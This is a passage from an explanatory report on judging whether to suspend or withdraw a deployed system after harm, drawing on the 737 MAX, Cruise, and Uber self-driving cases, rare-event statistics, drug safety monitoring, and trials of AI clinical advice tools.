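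The directive was also a poor guide for pilots. It did not mention MCAS, because FAA officials had removed the name from the draft, thinking an unfamiliar term would confuse crews. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The directive listed nine possible signs, which she considered too vague to identify the problem, and it required no training. The National Transportation Safety Board later criticised Boeing for overlooking how many alarms would go off at once. The FAA had responded to a systematic fault by relying more on pilots to correct it, a safeguard that had just failed.

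Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two of the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the crew switched off the stabilizer motor but then couldn't move the stabilizer by hand, and apparently switched the motor back on. KTVZ reports that engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing recommended grounding the aircraft because the two crashes looked alike. Some early evidence had pointed to separate causes, so senior officials waited for more detailed data before grounding it on 13 March.

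The grounding lasted 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA's review also found hazards that neither crash had revealed, including a rare computer failure that required quick action from the pilots, and wires that ran too close together. In November 2018, a Boeing official had told pilots that the repair might take "six weeks-ish". Anyone who leaves a faulty system running until it is repaired should assess the risk over a much longer period than the developer estimates.

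According to HSToday's summary of a later review, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process but lacked data on how pilots react when something goes wrong. The inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet.

The case against waiting was strong here partly because passengers had a safe alternative. If the FAA had grounded the aircraft in November 2018, most passengers could have flown on other airliners, though with delays and higher fares. The clinics' patients would face more missed emergencies without the assistant, so withdrawing it immediately could do harm. But the clinics might be tempted by a similar interim measure, a memo telling nurses to look out for infants with breathing trouble. Before relying on the memo, they should slip realistic test cases into the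 nurses' normal work and count how many the nurses catch.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

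The initial impact followed another driver's crash, which left the taxi very little time to react, but the dragging resulted from a systematic fault. The software mistook the collision for an impact on the side of the car, and Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after a side impact. Every car in the fleet would have made the same decision in the same situation.

In November, weeks after the accident, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to repair the fault. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that without the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by the time of the accident. If Cruise's estimate was right, the fault was serious but would rarely cause harm.

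By then the company had lost its permits, mainly because of a dispute over what it had told officials. On the day after the accident, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The DMV said they showed the video only up to the taxi's first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it and relied on the video to show it.

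The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both a risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete reports to the federal road safety regulator. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Cruise resumed some testing with safety drivers but never reopened its driverless service to the public. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

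It is hard to tell how much the lack of candour influenced the DMV, because officials learned about the dragging and Cruise's omission at the same time. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. That crash was less serious, but the DMV's response suggests that it was willing to use a restriction when the facts were not in dispute.

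The fault alone would probably have justified a short pause. Cruise could have told its cars to stay where they were after any collision, and officials could have watched the company replay the accident on the repaired software. The omission was a reason for a longer suspension. The DMV got most of its evidence about Cruise from Cruise, including the mileage and crash counts used in any comparison with human drivers. If the company left out the most important fact about a widely discussed accident, officials had reason to doubt its reports on minor incidents that nobody else had seen. They could reasonably keep the cars off the road until they had a way to check the data themselves.

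Whether Cruise's staff meant to deceive matters little for this purpose, because officials could not rely on the company's account either way. Intent is relevant to fines and prosecutions. A tougher response to concealment also gives other companies a reason to be open, provided regulators are more lenient with those that report a failure promptly and fully.

But poor candour does not show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, so it would not have justified a permanent ban. A regulator can demand direct access to data, or new managers, and then judge the cars on their record. Similarly, if the developer sent the clinics a log of the child's consultation with the crucial lines missing, they would have grounds to suspend the assistant despite its official rate of only 3 misses per 10,000, unless someone other than the developer had checked that figure.

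## What one event says about the rate of harm

The clinics approved the assistant because it missed only 3 emergencies in every 10,000 consultations, and the child's death adds one more miss. How much this should change their estimate of the miss rate depends on how many consultations the assistant has handled and how much they already knew about the rate.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose every consultation carries the same small chance of a missed emergency, and one miss makes the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows the *Poisson distribution*. If the clinics should expect μ misses on average, the chance of exactly *k* is

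P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1. In 20,000 consultations the clinics should expect 20,000 × 3/10,000 = 6 misses. The formula gives only a 16% chance of exactly 6, and a 39% chance of 7 or more.

After an accident, investigators know the count and want the rate. They usually report a *95% confidence interval*, a range from a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For a single event, the exact interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected events:

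- if μ were 0.025, the chance of one or more events would be 1 − e^(−0.025) = 2.5%;
- if μ were 5.57, the chance of one or none would be e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) = 2.5%.

A single event could come from a system that causes such a harm once in 40 periods as long as the one observed, or from one that usually causes five or six in each period. The higher rate is 220 times the lower. A few more events narrow this range only a little. The first estimate of the risk of brain infection from natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, rested on three cases.

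The usual shortcut, the count plus or minus twice its square root, gives a range of −1 to 3 events here, but the number of deaths can't be negative. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates of self-driving safety for using the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution behind this shortcut, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

If a system has been used *n* times without a failure, the *rule of three* gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. This is because when the expected number of failures, μ, is 3, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants. A side effect that none of them suffers could still affect 1 patient in 1,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception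 Systems Help* (2021) gives the factor as 2.99 for 95% confidence and as high as 9.21 for 99.99%.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's cars had driven "over 2 million autonomous miles" before the crash, according to Intelligent Transport's *Uber has chosen NVIDIA technology for self-driving vehicles*. If the total had reached 3 million by that night, the rate was 33 deaths per 100 million miles, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 186.

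The US average for human drivers was about 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, according to Brian Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a system safety mailing list. That rate is just inside the interval. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.036 deaths in 3 million miles, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.036), or about 3.5%. This figure assumes the cars were as safe as human drivers. The chance that they were that safe also depends on what people knew about the cars beforehand.

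The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2018), in *Uber's Fatal Crash*, wrote that the death "may not tell us much statistically, but neither is it reassuring". The figures support both points, but they are sensitive to the mileage. If Uber's cars had covered only 2 million miles, the interval would start at 1.27 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human average.

The human average is also a poor match for these cars. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber limited its Tempe tests to 45 miles an hour and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The national figure covers freeways, country roads, storms and drunk drivers. The 3.5% would fall to 2.4% if human drivers caused 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles in similar conditions, and rise to 5.8% if they caused 2. Comparing only pedestrian deaths would not solve the problem, because almost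 any death looks unusual to someone who chooses the category after seeing the victim.

Uber's record also reflects the work of the operators in the cars, who were there to take over when the software failed. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that Uber began phasing out the second operator in each car in autumn 2017. The mileage therefore includes driving with two operators and with one, and the death happened when there was only one.

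A better comparison uses local benchmarks and more frequent events. RAND, a US research organisation, puts the 2013 rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Human drivers at the national rate would cause about 0.09 deaths over that distance, so counting deaths would have shown almost nothing. The researchers could instead compare the rates of crashes in which any injury was reported. Waymo's cars had 0.6 of these per million miles.

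Minor crashes are useful only if everyone counts them the same way. Days before the Tempe death, the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations warned managers that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to Fortune (2018). At that rate, 3 million miles would include about 200 collisions. But the NTSB, using Uber's records from September 2016 onwards, lists only 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. A count of 37 would normally be enough to estimate a rate to within about 40%, but these two accounts of the same fleet differ by a factor of five, perhaps because they cover different periods and kinds of collision.

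The cause of the death was more informative than the mileage. The NTSB found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but was designed to wait a second before braking, to prevent sudden stops after false alarms. The operator was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the collision. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations simulated by Volvo.

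The fault was systematic, and the human check also failed. Every car of that model in the fleet ran the same software, so Uber had good reason to stop testing even though its fatality rate was very uncertain.

### The same death in a larger fleet

Now imagine a fleet that has had one death in 270 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three over that distance.

| One death in | 3 million miles | 270 million miles |
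|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected at 1.2 per 100 million miles | 0.036 | 3.2 |
| Observed rate per 100 million miles | 33 | 0.4 |
| 95% interval per 100 million miles | 0.8 to 186 | 0.01 to 2.1 |

The single death is evidence that the first fleet is more dangerous than human drivers and that the second is safer. If the first fleet's cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, exactly one death is seven times as likely as it would be if they were equally safe. If the second fleet's cars are twice as safe as human drivers, exactly one death is two and a half times as likely as it would be if they were equally safe.

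The evidence for the second fleet is still weak, because a fleet with the human death rate would have a 17% chance of one death or none over the same distance. RAND put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

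### Adding the death to earlier evidence

These intervals leave out everything known before the counting began. The clinics can combine their trial results with the new cases using *Bayesian* statistics. This method starts with a *prior*, which describes what someone believes about the rate, and revises it as data arrive.

For rare events, a convenient prior is the *gamma distribution*, a curve with two settings, *a* and *b*. It represents the same knowledge as having seen *a* events in *b* uses. After *k* more events in *n* more uses, the result is another gamma distribution with settings *a* + *k* and *b* + *n*, so the new estimate is

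rate = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*)

Suppose the assistant missed 12 emergencies in a trial of 40,000 consultations, which gives the official rate of 3.0 per 10,000. In the next 20,000 consultations it misses 7, including the case of the child who died. The new estimate is (12 + 7) / (40,000 + 20,000), or about 3.2 per 10,000. That would mean 127 missed emergencies a year instead of 120, compared with 200 under the alternative. Without the child's case, there would have been 6 new misses and the estimate would have stayed at 3.0.

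The new cases make it less likely that the assistant is worse than the alternative. After the trial alone, the chance that its true rate was above 5 per 10,000 was about 2.1%. After the 7 new misses it is about 1.3%, because 7 misses in 20,000 cases is only 3.5 per 10,000. The 95% range for the true rate narrows from 1.6 to 4.9 per 10,000 down to 1.9 to 4.7.

When the clinics were deciding whether to pause, they thought there was a 10% chance that something had gone wrong and the rate was now 7 per 10,000. If all 20,000 consultations came after the suspected change, finding only 7 misses lowers that chance to about 1.4%, because a rate of 7 per 10,000 would have produced about 14. So in the first days after the death, the clinics should count recent misses if their records allow it.

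The answer depends on how much weight the trial deserves. If the clinics think it differed from ordinary use, they can count it at a quarter of its size, as 3 misses in 10,000, and the estimate becomes 3.3 per 10,000. If they ignore it, they have only 7 misses in 20,000, with an exact interval of 1.4 to 7.2 per 10,000, and they could not rule out that the assistant is worse than the alternative.

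With very few events, the prior can matter more than the data. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a cautious method for people who can justify only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that their cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The method uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. A company that starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles without a death to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, while one that starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

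Zhao and colleagues then consider a company that has a death, blames "bad luck" and asks to keep testing. For the company that began with 90% confidence, their formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because cars that met the company's goal might almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that they fall short of it. The assistant's developer is in a better position because it said from the start that the assistant would miss 3 emergencies in 10,000. If it had promised near perfection, one miss would have been much stronger evidence against its claim.

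### Missing counts and the effects of publicity

This assumes that the clinics know how many emergencies the assistant missed. But a patient whom it wrongly sends home may recover, or go to a hospital that never tells the clinics. If the clinics hear of only half the misses, a recorded rate of 3 means a true rate of 6. That would be worse than the alternative, unless the alternative's misses go unnoticed just as often.

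Drug regulators have a similar problem with *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines in use. Patients, doctors and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many had the same reaction and didn't report it. Analysts therefore often compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular reaction. If 20% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 4% for other drugs, they have a reason to investigate, but they still don't know the rate among people who took the drug. To find that rate, they need medical records that cover everyone who took it.

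Publicity makes the reports harder to interpret. In the eight days after the Johnson & Johnson pause began, the count rose from six reports to 15 confirmed cases of a wider syndrome, probably in part because doctors were looking for cases. Drug-safety specialists call this *stimulated reporting*. They can partly correct for it by sorting cases by the date of the illness instead of the date of the report, but some older cases may also be reported only because of the news.

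The clinics could avoid much of this by checking which patients were admitted to hospital within three days of any consultation, both before and after the child's death. They should run the same check on patients who used the alternative, because otherwise they would be comparing a closely watched system with one that nobody is watching.

People can also mislead themselves by starting to count only because something has happened. The 3.5% figure for Uber applies to a company that someone picked out before the crash. If ten companies had each driven 3 million miles at the human rate, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one having a death, and that company would be the one in the news. Repeated checks likewise raise the chance of a false alarm. Someone who tests the assistant's record every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, has a 46% chance of at least one in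 a year.

Drug-safety researchers choose the outcomes, the comparison and the alarm threshold before they look at the data, and they set the threshold to allow for repeated checks. In the United States, researchers monitor new vaccines this way through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses medical records from several health care organisations. When a striking case prompts a suspicion, they can test it on data that exclude that case.

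The clinics could decide in advance to investigate if the assistant misses 17 or more emergencies in a four-week period. At a true rate of 3 per 10,000, they should expect about 9 misses per period and a false alarm roughly once in five or six years. If the rate rose to 7 per 10,000, they would have an 86% chance of an alarm within the first four weeks.

### Updates, clusters and averages

A constant rate also assumes that the system stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that changing a self-driving car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles. A repair after an accident therefore makes both the accident and the earlier safe miles less relevant. When Uber resumed tests in December 2018, it had changed how the software predicted people's paths and how it braked, and had put a second person back in the car. These changes made its earlier record a poor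 guide to how safe or dangerous the new system was.

Statisticians can model software that improves as its developers repair faults. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of reports on how often Waymo's test drivers had to take over, and forecast these frequent events reasonably well. They warn against using the same approach for rare and serious failures. The latest update might have made the software far more dangerous, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure. After each update, the clinics should rerun stored consultations on the new version before patients use it, and give old data less weight.

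Failures may also cluster when one outage or badly worded question affects several patients. Suppose the 12 misses in the trial came from three incidents of four misses each. The clinics would then have only three independent events, and the exact interval would widen from 1.6–5.2 misses per 10,000 to 0.6–8.8. The clinics should therefore check whether misses share a date, a clinic or a cause before using the Poisson formula.

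Finally, a system can be dangerous for one group even when its overall rate of harm is low. The infants in the earlier example account for 200 consultations a year, and the assistant misses 38 emergencies among them. Their rate is 1,900 per 10,000, even if the overall rate is still 3. The trial probably would not have revealed this, because it would have included only about 20 such infants. A trial can also include too few patients from a much larger group. If a tenth of the trial's patients were under five and the assistant missed no emergencies among those 4,000, their true rate could still be as high as 7.5 per 10,000 by the rule of three.

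Checking each group separately is the obvious remedy, but it leads to more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Replaying the child's consultation is a better way to investigate harm to infants, because it doesn't require waiting for more of them to be harmed.

### Monitoring algorithms

In 2021 Embi proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues describe what it could borrow from drug safety. They want patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers to be able to report suspected errors. Each report should include the technical details that the clinics saved on the first day, and should also describe the events leading up to the error and the working conditions, because automatic logs often lack this context.

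They also recommend evaluating systems again after approval, on data from other hospitals and later periods. Each system would come with a document listing its known failures by seriousness and frequency, with separate figures for different patient groups or a statement that no reliable figures exist. The clinics using the triage assistant would have learned in advance from such a document how little the trial showed about small children.

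Drug-safety specialists sometimes stop a drug, or give it again, to see whether a reaction disappears or returns. Balendran and colleagues recommend replaying an algorithm's error for the same purpose. They warn that hospitals that detect problems without investigating them may switch off a system that someone could have corrected. Their paper offers proposals but does not show that hospitals using them would have fewer accidents.

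Algorithms are also difficult to judge because their advice can change the outcomes used to judge them. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) call this *performativity* in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. They consider an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients it marks as high-risk would return without extra care, and follow-up appointments prevent 10 of those returns. The algorithm has helped 10 people, but only 20 of its warnings now count as correct, instead of 30.

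Similarly, the triage assistant could look better than it is because some of its missed emergencies are never recorded. Patients it sends home may get no tests that would show whether it was right. Its unnecessary referrals are easy to count because the patients it sends to hospital are tested.

One solution is to assign some treatments at random, with known probabilities, and adjust the results for those probabilities. Another is to estimate how doctors choose treatments, but this fails if they always follow the algorithm, because nobody then sees what would have happened otherwise. Feng and colleagues tested several approaches on simulated patients, making the algorithm less accurate after the first 500. A procedure that ignored the algorithm's effect on treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm in some scenarios and among the slowest in others. Of the procedures that accounted for this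 effect, the most effective checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. Random assignment helped only in some scenarios.

Their method limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients. Hospital readmissions are common enough for 4,000 patients to provide useful evidence, but the triage assistant would miss only one or two emergencies among that many. The clinics also can't randomly send home patients the assistant flags for urgent care. Nurses could phone a random sample of the patients it sent home, but at these rates 2,000 calls would find about one miss. Matching every consultation to hospital admissions would find far more misses, but not those where the patient recovered at home or died without reaching a hospital.

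## Comparing the system with what people would use instead

Even if the clinics knew for certain that the assistant misses 3 emergencies in every 10,000 consultations, they would still need to know what the same patients would do without it before deciding whether to remove it. Not all of those patients would do the same thing.

### The harm of removal

To estimate the harm of removal, the clinics can group patients by what they would turn to, work out the extra harm in each group and add up the results:

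harm of removal = sum over all groups of (users affected × difference in harm rates × severity)

The difference in harm rates is the alternative's rate minus the system's. A group with a negative difference would be better off without the system. Severity is how bad each harm is on average, measured, for example, by the share of missed emergencies that are fatal. If every miss counts equally, severity is 1. The example so far has only one group, so the harm of removal is 400,000 × (5 − 3)/10,000 × 1 = 80 missed emergencies a year.

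Now suppose a tenth of the patients would get no consultation, perhaps because they can't take time off work or nobody answers the phone at night. Some would recognise an emergency and go to hospital on their own, but 20 in every 10,000 would have an emergency and not get urgent care.

| What patients would turn to | Patients a year | Misses per 10,000 without the assistant | Extra missed emergencies a year |
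|---|---|---|---|
| The old arrangement | 360,000 | 5 | 72 |
| No consultation | 40,000 | 20 | 68 |
| All patients | 400,000 | 6.5 | 140 |

The harm of removal rises from 80 to 140 missed emergencies, although the assistant is as good as before. Each further 1% of patients without a consultation adds 6 missed emergencies, so the harm would reach 230 if a quarter of patients got no consultation.

The share of patients who would be left without a consultation can also reverse the decision. Suppose the assistant really misses 7 in 10,000. If every patient could go back to the old arrangement, removing the assistant would prevent 80 missed emergencies a year. But if more than about 13% of patients would get no consultation, removing it would do more harm than good. The clinics could do better by keeping it only for people with no other option, much as the FDA eventually limited the Johnson &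 Johnson vaccine.

Other patients might turn to something better. If 60,000 of the patients in the first row went straight to a hospital whose doctors miss only 1 in 10,000, the harm of removal would fall from 140 to 116. The hospital might then treat its other patients more slowly, and the clinics should count that harm too.

Misses may be more dangerous for patients who have spoken to nobody, because they have had no advice about when to seek help again. If 1 in 10 misses is fatal after a consultation and 1 in 5 without one, removal leads to about 22 deaths a year, compared with 14 if all misses were equally dangerous. In a case like this, the clinics should multiply each group's miss rate by the severity of its misses before subtracting.

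The 20 in 10,000 figure is the hardest of these numbers to find, because nobody keeps records of people who don't seek care. If the clinics can't estimate it, they can try a low and a high value and see whether the decision changes.

### Does the system really do better?

The formula also depends on the claim that the system outperforms its alternative. Researchers in Africa have tested language models as medical advisers in several ways, and the models' advantage shrinks as the tests more directly measure what happens to patients.

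*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared written answers from five models with those from doctors and senior nurses in Rwanda. The 5,609 questions came from 101 of the country's community health workers, who have limited training and are often the first to see a patient. Experts scored the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 measures, from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher than the clinicians, and Google's Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on average. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's.

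Part of the gap may be due to length, since the experts seemed to prefer the models' fuller answers. The doctors scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including what was important. The health workers also had no such doctors to ask, because the researchers were imitating a remote advice service that did not exist. According to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Rwandan health workers follow a national decision tree, which about 1,500 of them had in a smartphone app by December 2024. If they lost access to a model, they would go back to the decision tree, which Rutunda and colleagues did not test.

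Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried a similar tool, AI Consult, with real patients. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it finds. Penda randomly chose which clinicians would see the signals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 of these clinicians' visits, with and without the signals. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it.

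Patients reported little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain that gap, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and supplied several of the authors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to find out whether patients did better with the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. A *treatment failure* meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem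 such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

Those raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers got an *odds ratio* of 0.77, meaning the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

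The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failures, the effect the researchers designed the trial to detect, or that it raises the odds of failure by much more than 8%. But the tool might prevent a quarter of failures or none. A second, Bayesian analysis gave a range of 0.50 to 1.12, with a halving at the lower end.

The researchers estimated that the tool leads to 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, the same as the invented clinics. If the trial's patients were typical, withdrawing the tool would lead to about 2,000 more treatment failures a year, but the figure could be from 5,200 more to 400 fewer.

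The trial is even less informative about the kind of harm that makes the news. Fourteen patients with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 without it, and the interval for the tool's effect on these events runs from 70% lower odds to almost double. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, as saying that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care", and reports his estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 3 misses per 10,000 from 5, the triage clinics would need an even larger randomised trial, with about 157,000 patients in each group, or more than nine months of all their consultations.

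### Why better advice may not help patients

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 2,000 sets of notes from the trial. The odds that the expert considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Notes can improve this much while patients do about as well as before.

Most primary care patients recover regardless of what the clinician writes down. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet over 95% of the patients Penda reached from that group said they were feeling better. Some benefits of treatment also take longer to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but it would rarely affect a 14-day count of treatment failures.

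Reviewers who read only the notes may also overestimate the improvement. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker drafted a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was revised.

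The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said the model had helped them provide better care. But in the part of the study with proper blinding, the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced this by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

Academic physicians who had not met the patients reviewed the notes for 59 of them. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same 59 patients, the doctors who had met them reported a much smaller drop of 4 points, again within the range of chance. The researchers picked these patients because the doctors rated the original plan as especially harmful or saw a large change after revision, so the size of the improvement does not apply to patients in general.

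The results for laboratory testing were mixed. After seeing the model's output, the health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive.

The doctors were also an imperfect standard. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia comparison had abnormal results, and the doctors had failed to order a test for almost all of them. The academic physicians gave the model more credit for prompting treatment of high blood pressure, and they may have been right. But none of the patients received the care in either plan, so we can't tell from the study which reviewers better judged what would have helped.

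Good advice helps a patient only if the health worker follows it. In Kano, about half of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, and a third would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The model also had to rely on the health workers' notes. When the researchers gave it the doctor's observations instead, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

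Clinicians in Kenya had similar trouble with an earlier version of Penda's tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of them the advice ended up in the final notes. But in 118 cases, clinicians who used the tool completely removed a risk from their original notes.

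Today's models are much better than GPT-4o, so they would probably give less harmful advice. But clinicians could still ignore that advice, and it couldn't take into account a symptom that nobody recorded.

Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year if all of Penda's clinicians used it, but the trial's central estimate is only 2,000 fewer treatment failures. Anyone estimating the harm of removing a system should therefore start from differences in patients' health, even if those differences are uncertain, rather than differences in errors.

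Even that figure applies only where patients would otherwise get similar care. Penda's clinicians get regular audits and feedback from colleagues with or without the tool, so removing it might do more harm at a clinic with less support. Every patient in the trial saw a clinician, and the researchers did not study whether AI could help people who would otherwise see nobody. As the triage example shows, those people can bear much of the harm when a system is removed.

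### Japan's HPV vaccine

In June 2013, Japan's health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. *Japan's Ongoing Crisis on HPV Vaccination* reports that the ministry had added the vaccine to the national programme only two months earlier. News media had heavily covered the cases of girls who fell ill after vaccination, although later research found that the vaccine had not caused their illnesses.

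The vaccine remained legal and free for girls, but the share of eligible girls who had it fell from over 70% to less than 1%. The ministry's step was milder than a suspension but had almost the same effect as a withdrawal.

The main alternative was screening, which can find abnormal cells before they become cancer but can't prevent the infection. It was also a weak substitute because few young women took part. In 2019, only 15.1% of Japanese women aged 20 to 24 attended screening, according to *Effectiveness of HPV vaccination against the development of high-grade cervical lesions*. *Towards Global HPV Eradication* puts participation among Japanese women at about 40% in 2022, compared with roughly 80% in other high-income countries. The same drop in vaccination would probably have led to fewer deaths in a country where most women attended screening.

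In 2020 Simms and colleagues estimated the damage with a model of how HPV spreads, how cancers develop and how well screening and treatment work. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* summarises their result as 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007. It uses a much simpler model, which assumes that a woman's lifetime risk of cancer is proportional to her risk of infection, and its estimates are slightly higher for each birth year.

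Simms and colleagues compared what happened in Japan up to 2019 with what would have happened if coverage had stayed at about 70%. Their estimate therefore covers the whole crisis, including the news reports, which would have discouraged some parents whatever the ministry did. If coverage would have fallen to 35% anyway, only about half of the deaths would count as harm from removal.

Most of these deaths are still to come, but there are already signs of harm. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* reports rising rates of infection with the two most dangerous types of HPV among women who missed the vaccine, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21. The ministry resumed its recommendation after almost nine years and, as Vaccines Today reports, launched a campaign to vaccinate those who had missed it. The campaign can't fully make up for the delay, because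 the vaccine does not clear an infection that a woman already has.

### Rofecoxib

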